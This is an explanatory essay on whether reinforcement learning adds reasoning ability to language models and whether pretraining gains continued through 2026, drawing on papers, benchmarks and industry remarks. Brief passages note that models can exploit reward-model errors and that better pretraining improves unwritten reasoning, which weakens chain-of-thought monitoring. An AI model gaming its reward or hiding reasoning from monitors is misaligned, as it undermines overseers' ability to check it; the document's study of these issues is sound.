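### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it does have a ceiling, which is set by the pretrained model. They counted a problem as solvable if a model got it right at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is:

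1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 50% makes the model fifty times as likely to be right the first time, but only raises its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue and colleagues compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, one-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, while the share solved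 within 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the training made models better at finding answers they could already produce, but somewhat reduced the range of problems they could solve.

This is still a gain in ability for someone who wants one good answer, because few people can sift through 256 attempts to find the right one. The objection matters more for the future, because if reinforcement learning only draws on what pretraining supplied, its gains will eventually run out and progress will again depend on better pretrained models.

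One reply was that the original models often reached correct answers by guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another AI model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had read the original model's rare successes on 25 school-level problems and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. They had also found that original models overtook trained ones in programming with enough attempts, and it is nearly impossible to guess code that passes every test. Guessing probably explains only part of their result.

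Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) gave a more convincing reply in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew what the models had seen. Further training on problems in that range made the models more reliable but did not increase what they could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations did increase it, and the gain carried over to problems with up to 20. The gain disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. Yue and colleagues had used standard mathematics and coding tests, which pretraining already covers well, so both results can be right.

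Experiments on combining skills suggest the same conclusion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and use solution structures they had not seen. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts. The training had no effect if the model had never seen parts combined, even though the model could do each part separately.

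Under the advantage formula, very hard problems don't help because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain came partly from the teacher that supplied the solutions, so it can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

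Another option is to reward each correct step. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), this raised the frequency of a target behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, whereas rewarding only the final result failed. The paper presents the experiment as a challenge to Yue and colleagues, but by their measure the model could probably already produce the behaviour, since a 0.5% chance per attempt gives about a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

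### The newest evidence

Work from late 2026 largely confirms the original finding for mathematics and physics problems with a single answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning. Most of the gain came from finishing within the length limit or from answering correctly more reliably. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases.

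Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also found that a trained model's lead on AIME problems vanished at 256 attempts, where the trained model solved 61.4% and the original 61.6%. They then let the original model write the answers, substituting the trained model's choice of token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain on a single attempt, and the hybrid solved 67.5% within 256 attempts. Imitating reasoning models by forcing the original model to write "Wait" at fixed points more than halved its accuracy.

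The findings differ for agents, which act, see the result and act again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. Their individual actions were no better on average, but after the researchers inserted a mistake, the trained model chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases. It was better at recovering from errors, although its advantage shrank or disappeared when it was allowed only a few turns.

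This weakens the idea that a trained model does only what the original model could already do. The original model may easily take each action in a long task but almost never produce the whole successful sequence. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add little new ability on familiar problems with one answer, and more on long tasks or problems just beyond what pretraining covered. None of these experiments tested the leading companies' own models, which are larger and may have had far more reinforcement learning.

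### Tasks without checkable answers

The gains were uneven outside mathematics and code. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company added ordinary training examples and a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. R1 scored 87.6% on a test of open-ended requests, up from 24.7% for R1-Zero. Its score on short factual questions stayed at about 30%, so this training did not fix the model's gaps in knowledge.

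Reward models are a poor substitute for checking answers directly, because a model can learn to exploit their errors instead of giving better answers. For that reason, DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. *SARL* (2026), a paper on training without answer labels, still described the success of reinforcement learning as largely tied to tasks that a program can verify. Where DeepSeek had no reliable signal, it relied on people to annotate examples, similar to the work Andreessen said AI companies were hiring doctors and lawyers to do.

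## Larger training runs and measured progress up to December 2026

Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning models' scores without a larger pretraining run, so those scores could not show whether larger runs still improved models. The first public evidence came on 27 February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the model code-named Orion that had been the subject of pessimistic reports in November 2024.

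### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model the company's largest yet for chat and a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), but did not disclose the compute. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, wrote on X that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. Multiplying Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-4 by ten gives about 2 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest an increase slightly larger than the eightfold one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and far smaller than the hundredfold increase that Sevilla had said would be needed to judge scaling.

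OpenAI's announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

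GPT-4.5 closed 39% of the gap between GPT-4o's score and a perfect score on the factual questions, 38% on science, 30% on mathematics and 11% on software. The weak software result fits Bloomberg's report that Orion had trouble with unfamiliar code. GPT-4 had closed 36% to 55% of GPT-3.5's gap on MMLU, HumanEval and the bar exam, so this improvement looks smaller. But the tests differ, and GPT-4o was already better than the original GPT-4, which makes the gain from the larger run look smaller.

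Even so, many people were disappointed. Sam Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and a small reasoning model easily beat it at mathematics and software. Fortune (2025) wrote that the launch only highlighted OpenAI's struggle to stay in the lead. *On GPT-4.5*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, pointed out the oddity of OpenAI's safety documents describing the largest model the company had ever trained as "not a frontier model".

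GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, which was 15 times GPT-4o's launch price and 30 times GPT-4o's price by then. Glenn Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" in the note *GPT 4.5*. But a model can follow the scaling law exactly and still cost more than it is worth. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, which shows that the company did not find it worth running at that price.

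The comparison with o3-mini is also weak evidence about pretraining, because GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reinforcement learning used to make a reasoning model. A fairer test would have been to give GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o the same reasoning training and compare the results, but OpenAI published no such test.

GPT-4.5 also shows one way to work around the shortage of text. Its training data included text from partnerships and text that smaller models had written, as well as public data, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

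### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the model had improved because of better pretraining and post-training. He said that the gain from pretraining between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". Vinyals was promoting his employer's product on launch day, so his word alone is weak evidence.

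Google's published scores give it some support. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the factual test in the table above, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to explain that gain, because models learn most of their facts in pretraining and R1 still scored about 30% on short factual questions after DeepSeek's reasoning training.

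But Google did not say how much compute it had used. Better pretraining can come from more GPUs, cleaner data or a more efficient network, and only the first is directly relevant to the complaint that adding GPUs did not make models more intelligent.

### OpenAI's record of its own pretraining

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models' prediction error. Outsiders had argued about pretraining for two years without seeing a leading company's measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by Ilya Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed that companies use prediction error to agree on safety limits, and released OpenAI's figures as a first step.

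The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the prediction error in the scaling laws. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every token in the test set. The result is the average of the negative logarithms:

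log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

OpenAI measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year at the first rate and about 17% a year at the second. At the second rate, six months brought more improvement than the preceding three years had.

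For the first period, these figures support Andreessen and Horowitz's remark more strongly than anything published in 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), another post by Mowshowitz, points out that there was little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between therefore came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the exception. It scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, so the large training run that people had dismissed did produce a better predictor.

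The flat stretch would support the remark if OpenAI kept enlarging its pretraining runs and got little for it, and would count against the remark if OpenAI mostly stopped enlarging them. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues for the second explanation. Gw's account is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and idle computing capacity in quick succession. Gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. GPT-4.5 fits it well, because it was the only model of the period that was clearly much larger and the only one that clearly improved.

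Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, which would help test the claim about GPUs. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop in 2026 came from more chips and how much from using them better.

The measurements are limited by a small sample that consists entirely of code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made around 2024. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

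Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, calls the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also warns that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

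### What better pretraining brought in 2026

A lower prediction error matters to users only if it makes a model more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing improved as the error of the pretrained model fell. Some changes to the network's design also improved it. The researchers studied this ability because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out, which works less well if the model can reason without writing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the strong correlation between lower pretraining error and better unwritten reasoning.

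This is bad news for safety, but better pretraining apparently improves models' reasoning, separately from what they gain by writing at length. Early users of GPT-4.5 suspected that larger runs taught models only more facts and a smoother style. If that were true, the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it out should not have tracked prediction error so closely.

Less is known about the pretraining of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Mythos is a family of models above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew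 a METR chart of Anthropic's models and saw a substantial jump with Mythos followed by somewhat faster progress, but had to guess which unlabelled point was Mythos. If scaling up pretraining still improved models, one would expect a jump on moving to a larger family, but Anthropic has published no compute figure for Mythos and could have improved the later stages of training at the same time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

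Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, as Andreessen had objected in April 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining dozens of benchmarks. Each model has one unknown number for its capability, C, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, D, and another for how steeply scores rise with capability, s. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, using a standard formula from educational testing:

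expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If s is 1, raising C from D to D + 1 lifts the score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from D + 3 to D + 4 lifts the score only from 95% to 98%. Under the formula, a small gain near the top of an easy test can therefore represent the same increase in capability as a large gain on a harder one. The formula can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

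Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by roughly 8 points a year until April 2024 and by roughly 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. By this measure, progress was already speeding up when Horowitz said it had slowed down. The exact month is unreliable, since it falls five months before the first reasoning model was released, and a break fitted to noisy data can easily be off by that much. Horowitz was also comparing GPT-4 with models as old as GPT-2, and the index mostly does not cover that period.

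In a later analysis, Epoch AI checked four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit those three best, with the reasoning-model line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. This supports the narrow reading of the remark, because the analysis attributes the faster progress to a new method rather than to larger pretraining runs.

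OpenAI's prediction error dropped sharply in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that the error broke with its earlier trend but Epoch AI's index and a second capability index did not. To explain the discrepancy, METR's researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results. If the discrepancy is real, pretraining can improve much faster than before without an equally sudden change in measured ability, which is close to what Bloomberg's sources complained of in 2024.

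### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more intuitive measure of ability, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A one-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work for only an hour, or that it can reliably do everything a person can do in an hour.

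CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* puts GPT-3.5's horizon at 36 seconds. METR estimated horizons of about 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), more than two hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore grew at least fifteenfold in the 14 months after o1, doubling roughly every three and a half months, whereas METR had originally forecast a doubling every seven months.

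The newest time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the older ones. Few of METR's tasks take a person more than a day, so a handful of successes or failures can change a long horizon by many hours. In the title of its November 2026 capability update, METR described abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

By then, some evidence of progress came from outside benchmarks. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until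 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had managed this proof in more than 160 years, though a mathematician guided the work and a theorem is not the new law of physics that Horowitz had doubted a model could find.

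### Whether the leaders still sit close together

Andreessen had counted six models with about the same capabilities. A year later, the leading models were still close. Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 154 on Epoch AI's index, three points above GPT-5.1. At a rate of 15 points a year, that lead equaled about two and a half months of progress. Epoch AI's margin of error put Gemini 3 Pro's score between 151.5 and 158.4.

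The companies' ranking kept changing, though, in a way that a shared ceiling would not produce. In a 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author breaks the index down by company. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 acceleration, which let it overtake its rivals and dominate for a while. Anthropic did not accelerate until late 2025, when its rate of progress roughly doubled and it took the lead.

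Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to large-scale reinforcement learning. Others credit coding agents, which by then were helping to develop new models. If Nostalgebraist is right, there is reason not to extend the recent trend too far, because each company would have doubled its pace once, through one new method, and might not do so again. Either way, the companies drew level with a leader that was still improving. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download were some months behind.

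### What the two men said later

Andreessen later explained the models' similar capabilities in the same way. In *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, which a16z posted on 7 January 2026, he said that once one company proves something is possible, others with far fewer resources seem able to follow. His example was Kimi, a Chinese model that appeared to match GPT-5's reasoning on benchmarks within months and could run on one or two laptops.

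According to StationLM's transcript, he also mentioned a "periodic concern" online that models' capabilities are "topping out", the phrase he had used himself in 2024. He responded that people at the big laboratories had told him they had hundreds of new ideas, though they "might need to find new ways to scale". He did not mention his own earlier remark, but the possible need for new ways to scale is consistent with it.

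By spring 2026, Andreessen was more emphatic. In *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a Latent Space podcast interview that a16z posted on 3 April, he called himself "a complete believer" that the scaling laws will continue, according to StationLM's transcript. He compared them to Moore's law and said that both are predictions rather than real laws, and that they come true because they give engineers a target and investors a reason to fund the work. He said that progress will seem to be approaching walls, and that engineers will "punch through" them. His theory offers a reason for continued progress, but it makes the scaling laws hard to refute, because any slowdown can count as a wall that nobody has broken through yet.

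Andreessen thought well-informed sceptics had a reasonable case until the spring of 2025. Until then, they could argue that language models only completed patterns and made too many errors for medicine, law or serious programming. He thought o1 and then DeepSeek's R1 overcame these objections, and that progress in coding, agents and self-improvement followed. This account is consistent with his doubts in November 2024, although o1-preview was already out when he voiced them.

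Andreessen now held nearly the opposite of the 2024 complaint about GPUs. He expected chips to stay scarce for three or four years, much as Horowitz had predicted, and said that if GPUs were ten times cheaper and more plentiful, "the models would be much better", because companies would spend more on training. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of this, and roughly ten times the compute brought it moderate gains at a price few customers would pay.

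Andreessen acknowledged that people had trusted a growth curve too much before. In the mid-1990s internet traffic doubled every quarter, and telecom companies borrowed heavily to build for continued growth at that rate. Traffic growth slowed, and about $2 trillion was lost. He thought AI was different because rich, established companies were doing most of the building and every working GPU earned revenue immediately. This argument is about demand, and would hold even if each new GPU added little to what the models could do.

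Horowitz's later views are harder to find. He discussed the AI market in a16z's *Ben Horowitz on Investing in AI* (January 2026). According to the firm's summary, he explained why application design and the coordination of several models matter more than the size of any one model. The summary does not mention a ceiling. His emphasis suits a firm that invests heavily in applications, and it is also what one would expect from someone who doubted in 2024 that size alone would keep improving models.
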